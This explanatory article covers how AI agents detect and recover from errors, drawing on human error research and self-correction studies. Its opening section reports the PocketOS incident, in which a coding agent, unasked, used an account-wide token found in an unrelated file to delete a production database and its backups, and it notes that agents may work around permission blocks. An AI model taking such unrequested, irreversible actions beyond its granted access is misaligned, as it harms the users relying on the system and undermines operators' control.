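# Self-correction by AI agents and designing for recovery from their errors

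## What recovery from an agent's error involves

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions through software tools and reading their results. Companies now let agents operate databases, cloud servers, browsers and payment systems. These agents act on live systems in place of human operators, and like human operators they sometimes make mistakes. Recovery is all the work needed after a wrong action to return the system, and the people who depend on it, to where they should be. An agent can do some of this work through self-correction, which means revising its own earlier output or action. How much of the rest is possible depends mostly on choices people made long before the error, such as where to keep backups.

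A deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small software company, involved nearly every part of this problem. PocketOS and its hosting company both published detailed accounts, which differ on points that matter for recovery.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes an AI agent's error at the company in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a hosted database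 keeps its data.

To do this, the agent needed an access token, which works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to the application programming interface (API) of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The request called the volumeDelete operation with the identifier of the volume that held the production database, the one customers used. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups attached to the volume.

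Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored its newest accessible backup, which was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations while renters arrived to collect cars. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), the recovery appeared to be complete.

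### Where the two accounts differ

Nobody disputes what the agent did. The disagreement is about the token and the backups, and to a lesser degree about the API.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens had no scopes at all. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab rejects the claim about scopes. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it, and Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave Crane more access than he needed.

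Part of Crane's complaint still holds. The tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in how much of the account they can access, but he describes none that permits some operations and forbids others. He mentions fine-grained permissions only for OAuth, a log-in scheme for outside apps. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion, but nobody could have used it to manage the live site's domains. Going by his description, a token limited to production would still have given access to the production volume.

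The two men agree about how the API worked. Railway's web dashboard delayed a deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel it. The API ran the same deletion at once, "with no way to undo it". Abdelwahab calls this a legacy endpoint and writes that the agent skipped past the safeguards by using it. That wording makes the request sound more devious than it was, because Railway's own documentation described the operation. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a user posting as antjanlaban (2026) asked for help in *Postgres volume lost* after mistakenly deleting a production volume, the wrong one of two, with the same call. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

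It is less clear what happened to the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that he had never had real backups, only a second copy inside the same blast radius (everything that a single error or credential can damage). Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the interface. He adds that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, whether or not the customer has configured backups, but he does not specify which copy the recovered data came from. Either way, PocketOS could not reach that copy, and the employee who answered antjanlaban had offered no such copy. Publicity may have helped PocketOS get its data back.

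Railway then changed the API so that every deletion is a soft delete, which hides the data for 48 hours before destroying it. It now delays the deletion of backups as well.

### The agent loop and the harness

In this incident, Claude Opus 4.6 was the model and Cursor supplied the harness, the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools and keeps its records. On each turn, the harness assembles a text from the standing instructions, the user's task and the history so far. The model continues that text, and its continuation may include a tool call, which is a structured request to run something such as a shell command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the history and gives the model the longer text. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, or until the harness or a person stops it.

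A rule written in an agent's instructions can therefore influence what the model produces, but only code can block a command, either in the harness or in the system that receives the request. The PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but that prohibition was only text in the model's context. Crane, who had configured such rules and was paying for what he regarded as the best model on sale, afterwards described system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing".

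The loop also limits what an agent can find out about its own errors, because its information about the outside world comes from tool results and what people tell it. If the agent deletes the wrong volume, it receives a message that the deletion succeeded, which may not show that the volume belonged to production. To find that out, the agent would need a reason to make another call and look up where the volume was mounted.

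Agents can now do a lot of work between human checks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, estimated that the leading models of early 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person around 50 minutes, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The 50 minutes are a human expert's working time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so the figure indicates how much work an agent can take on alone, not how long it runs. The agent may finish much sooner, which leaves people less time to step in.

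### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, and it can lie dormant for years. When some event activates it, part of the system enters a wrong state, called an error. A failure occurs when the service stops doing what it should for its users.

PocketOS had several dormant faults on the morning of 24 April. An account-wide token was in a file the agent could read, the API deleted volumes immediately, and a single request could delete the data along with the backups that the customer relied on. The agent's request activated all of these faults, and the resulting error was a production system with no database volume. The failure that Crane describes most vividly came on Saturday morning, when rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were.

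The distinction is useful because recovery aims to keep an error from becoming a failure. If someone fixes the wrong state quickly enough, users never notice. The recovery window is the time between an error and the point after which nobody can prevent or undo its harm. It was at least 48 hours for a deletion through Railway's dashboard and officially zero for one through the API, though for PocketOS it turned out to be longer because Railway held another copy. One incident can have several windows. PocketOS's data was still recoverable on Monday, but by then Saturday's rentals had gone ahead without it.

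In everyday speech and in psychology, "error" means the wrong act, not the wrong state that follows it. "An agent's error" nearly always has this sense.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error classify errors by what went wrong. A slip is an action that differs from what the person intended, such as typing the identifier of one volume while meaning another. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to take a planned backup first. A mistake is an action carried out as intended but based on a wrong plan or belief.

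Applying these words to a language model takes care because it is not obvious what a model intends. The plan it wrote before acting is a workable substitute for its intention. If the model wrote that it would delete volume A and then sent a request to delete volume B, that is a slip. If its instructions required a backup before any change, and fifty tool calls later it made a change without one, that looks like a lapse.

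The PocketOS deletion was most likely a mistake. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether environments shared the volume. If so, the agent meant to delete the volume but acted on a false belief about what that would affect.

That reply is weaker evidence than Crane's word "confession" suggests. The model generated it afterwards, in answer to a pointed question, with the whole history in its context. It is a plausible reconstruction, but it may not describe the process that produced the request. It also slightly overstates the violation. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in *git*, the program developers use to track versions of their code, and the deletion was a request to a hosting company's API. The deletion plainly went against the spirit of the rule, but a filter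 that enforced the rule's literal wording would have allowed it.

Without a record of what the actor believed, slips and mistakes can be impossible to tell apart. The user antjanlaban meant to remove one of two conflicting volumes and removed the one with the data. That was a slip if the user knew which was which but pasted the wrong identifier, and a mistake if the user had mixed the two up. The forum post fits both explanations. A slip is easier to catch, because the actor can see that the result differs from the plan. The result of a mistake matches the plan, so the actor can't notice the error until information arrives from elsewhere.

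### Four steps of recovery

People say that an agent "corrected itself" when it has done any one of four different things: noticed that something was wrong, located the cause, corrected its course, or restored what it had damaged. Success at one is poor evidence of success at the next.

The PocketOS agent did best at the noticing step, but it succeeded only in part. It recognised the deletion as an error and described it in damning terms when Crane, who had already discovered the loss, asked about it. He does not report that the agent flagged the error unprompted, as an unattended agent would need to do.

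The agent identified only part of the cause. It blamed its own unverified guess and its failure to read Railway's documentation. In the passage Crane quotes, it doesn't mention the reach of the token, the missing delay in the API or the layout of the backups. A designer who took this diagnosis as complete would probably write a stricter instruction and leave the token in the same file, where the next agent to make a bad guess could find it.

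Correcting the course means changing what happens next. The agent named two better options, asking Crane first or finding a non-destructive fix. Either would have prevented the incident if the agent had done it before the request, but afterward they could only prevent a second one. Abdelwahab claims that agents do badly at this step too, tending to keep going after a mistake and sometimes making things worse while trying to repair it. He gives no figures, and neither account describes the PocketOS agent doing this.

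The agent could not have restored the volume it destroyed, even with a perfect understanding of its error. Restoring data requires a surviving copy, an operation that puts the copy back, and the authority to run that operation. The agent's token had the widest access that Railway issued to a customer, which was enough to destroy the volume, but the API had no request that would restore it.

An action is reversible, as the term is used here, when someone entitled to restore the earlier state can restore it in full. Railway turned out to be able to reverse the deletion, but Crane and the agent acting with his credentials could not. Neither of them could have known on Friday that Railway would succeed.

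Restoring data can also create new inconsistencies. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, the records at its payment processor, Stripe, remained current. Customers who had signed up after the backup was made had no account in the restored database, but Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. The return of the full data on Monday presumably left a smaller reconciliation to do, since the rental firms had been working from the restored backup over the weekend.

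Railway has since given some of this power to its customers and their agents. In September, it introduced terminal commands that restore a database to its state at a chosen moment (*Changelog #0306*, 2026). The restored copy goes into a separate service and the source database stays unchanged, so a badly chosen restore does no further damage. An agent could use these commands to carry out the fourth step itself, if the archive they restore from survives whatever destroyed the data. To choose the right moment, it would first have to notice the error and work out when the damage began.

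## How people catch their own errors, and what corresponds in an agent

An agent has to know about an error before it can repair it. The same is true of people, and since the 1960s psychologists have studied how they find their errors. Much of that work concerns typing, arithmetic and flying, so it doesn't transfer directly to language models, but it does give designers a list of ways errors are detected and some figures for how well they work.

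### Four ways an error comes to light

Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, examined nearly 600 slips and mistakes that people had recorded in diaries, and sorted them by what had revealed each one.

People sometimes detect an error from the action itself. Typists often know that they have hit a wrong key without looking at the screen. Correction can start even earlier, according to *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005), a review of this research. In reaction-time experiments, the muscle for the wrong response often began to contract, but the person suppressed the response in time. These false starts were ten times as common as completed errors.

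More often, people notice an error because the outcome looks wrong. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes a pilot who meant to preselect a frequency on the second radio channel but changed the active one. The crew noticed when the radio went quiet. According to Sellen's analysis, people catch errors this way only if they expected something in particular, can perceive the effect, are paying attention, and connect the surprise with their own action.

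The environment can also stop an action from going further. Sellen calls this a limiting function, and other psychologists call it a forcing function. For example, the wrong key won't turn in a lock. In another of Alexander's cases, a flight computer rejected a first officer's entry twice before the officer discovered that the computer was in the wrong mode.

Finally, someone else may point the error out.

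Alexander reports figures from Sellen's 1990 account of the diary research, in which 75 people recorded their errors. The participants detected 39.5% of the errors from their outcomes, 15.6% through other people, 11.2% from the action itself and 7.6% through limiting functions. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen treated separately because people discover them when something reminds them of what they had meant to do. A diary can only contain errors that its owner eventually learned about, so these shares don't show how many errors people miss.

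Reason (1990), in the chapter *The detection of errors*, divides the ways people catch errors more coarsely into self-monitoring, cues from the environment, and other people. Reason starts from the premise that no amount of psychological insight or technical assistance will eliminate errors, so people in dangerous jobs need better ways to limit the consequences.

### How often people catch their errors

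Researchers usually report detection rates by the level of performance at which an error occurs. Skill-based errors are slips and lapses in practised routines that need little attention. Rule-based errors are mistakes in which someone applies a bad rule, or a familiar rule to a situation it doesn't fit. Knowledge-based errors are mistakes made while working out a problem for which the person has no rule.

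Most of the numbers on how people catch their own errors come from two laboratory studies, both summarised by Alexander. In 1984, Allwood had 16 people think aloud while solving two statistics problems. They caught 69% of their errors. In 1987, Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using a database under two conditions. They caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors.

| Experiment | Skill-based errors caught | Rule-based errors caught | Knowledge-based errors caught |
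|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood, statistics problems | 87% | 52% | no figure |
| Rizzo and colleagues, database tasks of varying complexity | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, finding different items in the same record | 95% | 94% | 68% |

The usual claim is that people catch slips far more often than mistakes, and Allwood's results support it. In the database experiment, the claim holds only when slips are compared with knowledge-based mistakes, and clearly in only one of the two conditions.

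Aviation safety material often gives a single average of 86% for skill-based errors. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an online reference work, gives that figure, along with 73% for rule-based and 70% for knowledge-based errors, but cites no study for any of them. The database experiment also has a rate of 86%, but for all error types combined. Either this is a coincidence or someone mislabelled the number. The unweighted average of the three skill-based rates in the table is 89%, so the 86% figure is plausible. But its origin is unclear, and the experiments themselves are safer to quote.

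SKYbrary also estimates, again without a source, that people both detect and correct about 70% of skill-based errors, 50% of rule-based errors and 25% of knowledge-based errors. If this is even roughly right, people fix only about a third of the knowledge-based errors they notice.

Detection rates are lower when people inspect finished work. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reviews studies in which individual code inspectors found 40% to 60% of errors and groups found 70% to 80%. By Panko's admittedly rough figures, people catch 85% to 99% of slips and lapses in spreadsheets, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as a missing requirement.

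### Why a wrong plan is harder to catch

To notice an error, a person has to compare what happened with some standard, which for a slip is what they intended to do. One of Alexander's captains understood a clearance to descend to 8,000 feet but set 3,000 in the altitude window. Comparing the window with the intended altitude would show the error at once.

Another captain, new to the aircraft, was waiting for the automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet before levelling off to land. He didn't know that the callouts don't sound when the aircraft descends too quickly, and he landed very hard. As in any mistake, his actions matched his plan, so only the outcome, something in the environment that blocked him, or another person could expose the error. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, points out that the ideal plan is not always obvious, so people can go on debating a mistake even after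 they have found it.

Panko's proofreading figures show the same effect, with a dictionary as the standard. Readers catch about 85% to 95% of typing errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word. Similarly, when an agent tries to delete a volume, a request with a garbled identifier fails because it matches nothing, but one with the valid identifier of the wrong volume goes through.

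This explanation makes it puzzling that people catch mistakes as often as they do. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, argue that the standard need not exist in advance, because a strange result can remind people of the knowledge that shows it is wrong. This fits the 1987 experiment, in which people usually caught slips by suddenly recognising the error but caught most knowledge-based mistakes by first becoming suspicious of a result. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, studied people working on two statistics problems and found that the most common sign of trouble was an extreme value. Participants detected only 25 of their 56 errors, and a mistake that produced a believable number would give them no reason to be suspicious.

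Commitment to a plan can also keep someone from seeing evidence against it. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Woods in which operators readily caught their own errors of execution but needed an outsider to find their errors of diagnosis. In a 1997 study by Doireau and colleagues, outside observers detected mistakes more easily than slips. That makes sense if the main obstacle is belief in the plan, which an observer needn't share.

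### Who catches errors in real work

Alexander tested these ideas on reports that flight crews had filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American incident database. Of 1,091 reports, 245 described a specific error and how it was detected. In the 224 cases where the reports identified who caught the error, air traffic control did so in 53%, the person who made it in 24%, the other crew member in 19% and other ground staff in under 5%.

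Pilots in this database were no better at catching their own slips than their other errors. They caught 14% of their slips, 26% of their lapses and 19% of their mistakes, and the differences in who caught each type were not statistically significant. Selection probably explains much of this. As Alexander notes, pilots correct most slips before anything worth reporting happens, so the database contains the slips they didn't correct in time.

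Nearly all errors can go unreported. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. Scaled up to a year, the observations implied about 51,000 errors, compared with 36 filed reports.

When someone in the cockpit caught the error, the most common prompt was a routine check, at 31% of cases, compared with 13% for alarms and 4% for limiting functions. Routine checks mattered most for lapses, prompting nearly half of the detections. Allwood's students found only 2% of their execution errors and 5% of their wrong methods by checking without a prior suspicion. The difference is probably because procedure requires pilots to check at set points, while the students chose when to check.

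People also discover errors after finishing a job. In *Individual Latent Error Detection (I-LED) in UK Naval Aircraft Maintenance*, Saward (2017) studied engineers who later remembered errors such as leaving a tool in an engine bay. The time, the place or some other cue usually triggered the memory. Deliberate review appeared to work best within two hours of the error and in the same surroundings.

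### How a system can respond to an error

Lewis and Norman, in their 1986 chapter *Designing for Error*, describe six ways for a computer to respond to input it can't carry out:

- It can block the user from going on, a response they call a "gag".
- It can warn the user and leave the decision to them.
- It can do nothing, so that the user has to work out why the command had no effect.
- It can correct the input itself.
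- It can open a dialogue about the problem.
- It can ask the user to teach it what the unfamiliar input means.

Everyday products use several of these. The *Errorproofing Lens*, a collection of design patterns from imaginari.es, includes the bevelled corner that stops a SIM card going in the wrong way round. It also includes Google's "Did you mean…?", with the condition that users must be able to undo or ignore the correction.

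The choice matters especially for an agent because its only information about a call is what the tool returns. If a tool does nothing and returns an empty result, the agent may treat that as success. If a tool silently corrects a misspelt identifier, the agent may act on the wrong object. A warning helps only if the agent responds to it or the harness passes it to a person, as approval prompts do.

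All six responses also depend on the system detecting that the input is faulty. In the PocketOS case, Railway's API received a well-formed request with a valid token, so it had nothing to block or query.

Class slides from the College of Wooster list Norman's later design rules: find the true cause of errors, check whether an input is sensible, make actions reversible, make errors easier to discover, guide the person towards the right action and add constraints. A sensibility check can catch a request that is valid but implausible, such as deleting a production volume during a staging task. Reversibility helps even when every check has failed, if someone notices the error while it can still be undone.

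Rizzo and colleagues object that Lewis and Norman's guidelines deal mainly with slips. Their own guidelines are meant to give people more information for spotting a wrong plan, including logs of past activity, early results and easy comparisons between outputs. For a steel mill's scheduling program, they designed an error message with a "Since..." button that explained every invalid part of a command, including conflicts with the user's own earlier choices. Ordinary error messages tend to report only the first fault. An agent that receives one may fix a single argument and resubmit, when the full list would have shown that the whole request rested on a wrong idea.

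### Counterparts in an agent

Each way people catch their own errors has a rough equivalent in the agent loop. The table adds a row for lapses, since people discover those by being reminded.

| How a person notices | Counterpart in an agent | Main weakness of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the action | Re-reading its reasoning and the tool call | It has no bodily feedback, and it wrote the plan it checks against |
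| Seeing a wrong outcome | Reading tool output | A success message may not show what the action affected |
| Meeting a forcing function | Receiving a permission or type error | The agent may look for a way around the block |
| Hearing from someone else | Review by another model or a person | The reviewer may share the agent's beliefs or see only its account |
| Remembering an omitted step | Finding the step in its instructions or task list | The text may no longer be in its context |

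Of the ways people catch their own errors, monitoring an action has the weakest equivalent in an agent. Typists get a signal from their fingers that is separate from their plan and arrives while they are still typing. A model has only text. It can find a slip by comparing the identifier in its plan with the one in its call, but in the basic loop the harness runs the call as soon as the model finishes writing it, so a volume deleted by mistake may be gone before the model rereads the call. A designer can add a pause for rereading before risky calls.

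Re-reading helps much less with mistakes. The agent's record of its intention is text it generated itself, which may leave out whatever produced the call. If the text does contain the false belief, such as the PocketOS agent's guess about staging, the call will match the plan.

Tool output can expose a false belief, but Sellen's conditions still apply. The agent needs an expectation specific enough for the output to contradict. "The deletion will succeed" is not specific enough, but the agent can look up whether "this volume is mounted only in staging", preferably before it deletes anything.

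A forcing function may stop an agent without making it reconsider. The PocketOS agent treated its credential mismatch as a problem to fix, much as people work around obstacles. A permission error therefore protects only what the agent can't reach with its other credentials and tools.

The aviation data suggest that a good reviewer has its own source of information. Air traffic controllers have their own view of where an aircraft is and don't depend on the pilot's description. A second model that reads only the first one's transcript has no such independent view, and if it is a copy of the same model, it may find the same wrong assumption reasonable. A reviewer who can query the live system has a view more like the controller's.

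The comparison with people is most misleading for lapses. Someone who forgets an intention usually still has it in memory, and a cue can bring it back hours later. When an agent skips a required backup, the instruction may still be in its context, in which case a reminder or a scheduled check may work. But a harness that shortens a long history to fit the model's limit may have removed the instruction. No cue can bring it back then, so the harness has to restore the text. An agent also won't recall the missed backup after it finishes work, because the model produces nothing once the loop has stopped. Designers who want the kind of review that helped Saward's engineers have to schedule it, ideally while the full record of the work is still available.

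## Measuring whether a model can correct its answers without outside feedback

Re-reading its own work is the only way an agent can look for errors without outside help. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises an answer without test results, tool output or human comments. They have studied it mostly on questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. These experiments measure how well a model judges its own work, and an agent without outside checks has only that judgement to rely on. They don't show how well an agent can repair damage, because a deletion is much harder to undo than an answer.

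### The basic test

The experimenter asks a model a question, asks it to review its answer, and then asks for a final answer. Some versions also require a written critique before the final answer. The experimenter then checks the first and final answers against an answer key. The model may be right both times, wrong then right (a repair), right then wrong (a new error), or wrong both times.

Many papers report only accuracy before and after self-correction, which shows the net change but not how many answers were repaired or broken. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and tracked whether each answer was right or wrong at both stages. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but the model had repaired 122 answers and broken 159. OLMo-3-7B solved 533 of the 1,319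 grade-school maths problems in GSM8K both before and after its review. The procedure kept the first answer unless the model voted to change it, and none of the 1,301 readable answers changed.

### Why the early results conflicted

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an output, criticise it and rewrite it, up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. The largest gains came on tasks with no single right answer, such as dialogue replies, where GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On maths the gain was at most 0.2 points, which Madaan and colleagues attributed to models not noticing their errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good.

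*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction mainly on reasoning questions and found that it lowered accuracy. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, probably because the wrong options were plausible and being asked to review its answer encouraged it to pick another.

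Huang and colleagues attributed earlier gains from self-correction to how researchers had set up their experiments. Some had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision without it.

Other gains came from a weak first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, and the review prompt gave fuller instructions than the original prompt. Madaan and colleagues reported that self-correction raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answers covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

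The paper also found that voting made better use of extra model calls than debate did. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy. Choosing the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the conflicting papers and found that they addressed different questions: whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final output beats what other methods produce at similar effort. A paper could claim that the answer to the first question is yes when its results only support a yes to the third. The survey calls a set-up unrealistic if it uses information nobody would have in practice, such as the right answers, and unfair if the first answer is worse than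 the model could have given with the information available for the correction.

After setting those papers aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence, up to May 2024, that prompting alone made models correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as questions whose answers split into parts the model can verify one at a time. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale training for correction did help. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing good feedback.

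Weak baselines are still a problem. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) introduces CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on seven datasets, using roughly 100 questions from each. Averaged over several models, one of these methods, Self-Refine, gained 6.7 points on competition maths and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. But the average GPQA score before correction was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Some of the gain may come from repairing badly prompted or unreadable first answers. On GSM8K, Self-Refine gained 5.3 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning in the first answer gained 5.5. Another method, Reflexion, lost 18.8 points on GSM8K without its usual outside tools.

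### When another round helps

Let A be the share of first answers that are right. Let c be the correction rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that a review repairs, and let e be the error introduction rate, the share of right answers that it breaks. After one round the accuracy is

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)c

The first term is the right answers that survive and the second is the repairs. The total is larger than A only if (1 − A)c is larger than Ae, which rearranges to

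c/e > A/(1 − A)

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, then reviews its answers and corrects 10% of its errors. If it also changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, it gains 10 correct answers and loses 18, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.2%. If it changes only 0.5% of them, it loses 4.5 on average and accuracy rises to 90.55%. Accuracy stays the same when that rate is about 1.1%.

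The requirement gets much stricter as models become more accurate. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition, under which c, the share of wrong answers the model corrects, must be more than 3 times e, the share of right answers it breaks, at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times e at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time and breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

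This accounts for much of GPT-4's poor showing in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. It got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after one review. Reitich shows that, with only nine errors to repair, it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. It could have repaired all nine errors and still scored 183. A less accurate model with the same c and e might have improved.

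If the two rates stayed constant over many rounds, accuracy would approach c/(c + e) whatever its starting point. In the example, that is 83.3% when e is 2% and 95.2% when e is 0.5%. Real rates probably don't stay constant, since the easiest repairs come first. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also reports that models get worse at recognising right answers that remain in a correction loop, which would raise e.

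The condition gives equal weight to fixing an error and introducing one. Zhang adds a weight, w, for cases where breaking something that works is w times as bad as leaving an error in place. The ratio c/e must then exceed wA/(1 − A). With A at 90% and w at 5, c has to be more than 45 times e. A weight that large may well be appropriate for an agent reviewing a working configuration on a live system, though Zhang's experiments use only equal weights.

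### Measurements from 2026

In 2026 Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested this condition on two sets of maths problems and one of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points from repeated revision, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and four others lost accuracy. (The abstract gives the number of models as seven, but three and five make eight.)

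All the models that avoided a loss had an e below 0.5%, which Liu and Meng describe as a sharp boundary. This figure applies to these models on these questions and can't be a general boundary, because the condition also depends on A and c. In the example above, an e of 1% would still leave a small gain.

Liu and Meng then tried a verify-first prompt, which has the model check its answer before changing it. GPT-4o-mini's e fell from 2% to 0%, and its accuracy went from dropping 6.2 points to rising 0.2. An e of 2% can lower accuracy by at most 2 points per round, so the 6.2-point loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models already below the boundary. When e is zero, every repair raises accuracy, so a gain of 0.2 points means that GPT-4o-mini repaired very little. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can stop a model from harming its answers, but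 that raising c probably takes training. They also tested a method that used the model's own confidence to stop harmful revision, but asking for that confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) describes a related technique that doesn't require a first answer from the model. The prompt supplies an arbitrary answer and asks the model to check it before solving the problem. The rationale is that checking is easier than solving and leads the model to reason about the problem in a different way.

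In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found more gains than losses with five models. They chose tasks where they expected a second look to help, so their results are less surprising but more useful for understanding why it helps. One task, SAT, is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The others were BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Stav and colleagues report repairs and new errors as shares of all questions. Dividing the repairs by the share of answers that were wrong at first gives c, and dividing the new errors by the share that were right at first gives e.

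| Model and task | A | c | e | c/e | c/e needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.7% | 57.5% | 0.7% | over 80 | 1.5 | +22.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open-ended | 80.9% | 9.4% | 0.5% | about 19 | 4.2 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple-choice | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 7.2 | 5.3 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, BBEH open-ended | 38.2% | 23.9% | 25.1% | 0.95 | 0.62 | +5.2 |
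| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.5% | 18.6% | 51.5% | 0.36 | 0.20 | +7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple-choice | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.5 |

On SAT problems, a model can check its answer against the formula, and revision removed about two thirds of the initial errors on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, Flash Lite abandoned more than half of its right answers, and its score still rose 7 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. This looks more like trying another option than recognising an error. An agent that behaved this way would undo more than half of its correct work.

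Self-correction generally seems to work better when a task's answers are easier to check. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate the BBEH sub-tasks, and the gains from revision correlated with the ratings for checkability (0.65) and for how much reasoning the sub-task required (0.54). Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse at Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, after review, when it replaced its clue about 99% of the time. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which covers programming with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models, also attributes recovery overwhelmingly to the task.

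Zhang's results are more mixed. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Zhang also tried five review prompts on BoolQ with 11 models. Every prompt lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least, and with the more forceful prompts the models changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. One of Zhang's largest gains, from 17.4% to 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, may reflect a set-up that produced unusually weak first answers, since the models in CorrectBench, including this one, averaged 86% on their first attempt at GSM8K.

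A system can review only some of its answers. Zhang trained gates, small classifiers that use features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to select which answers to review. Reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't trained on.

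The rates c and e depend on more than the model. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and the model broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the prompt also included another model's material, which was meant to help. Using the condition therefore requires measuring both rates on the task, prompt and context that the agent will have.

### Errors in a model's own turn

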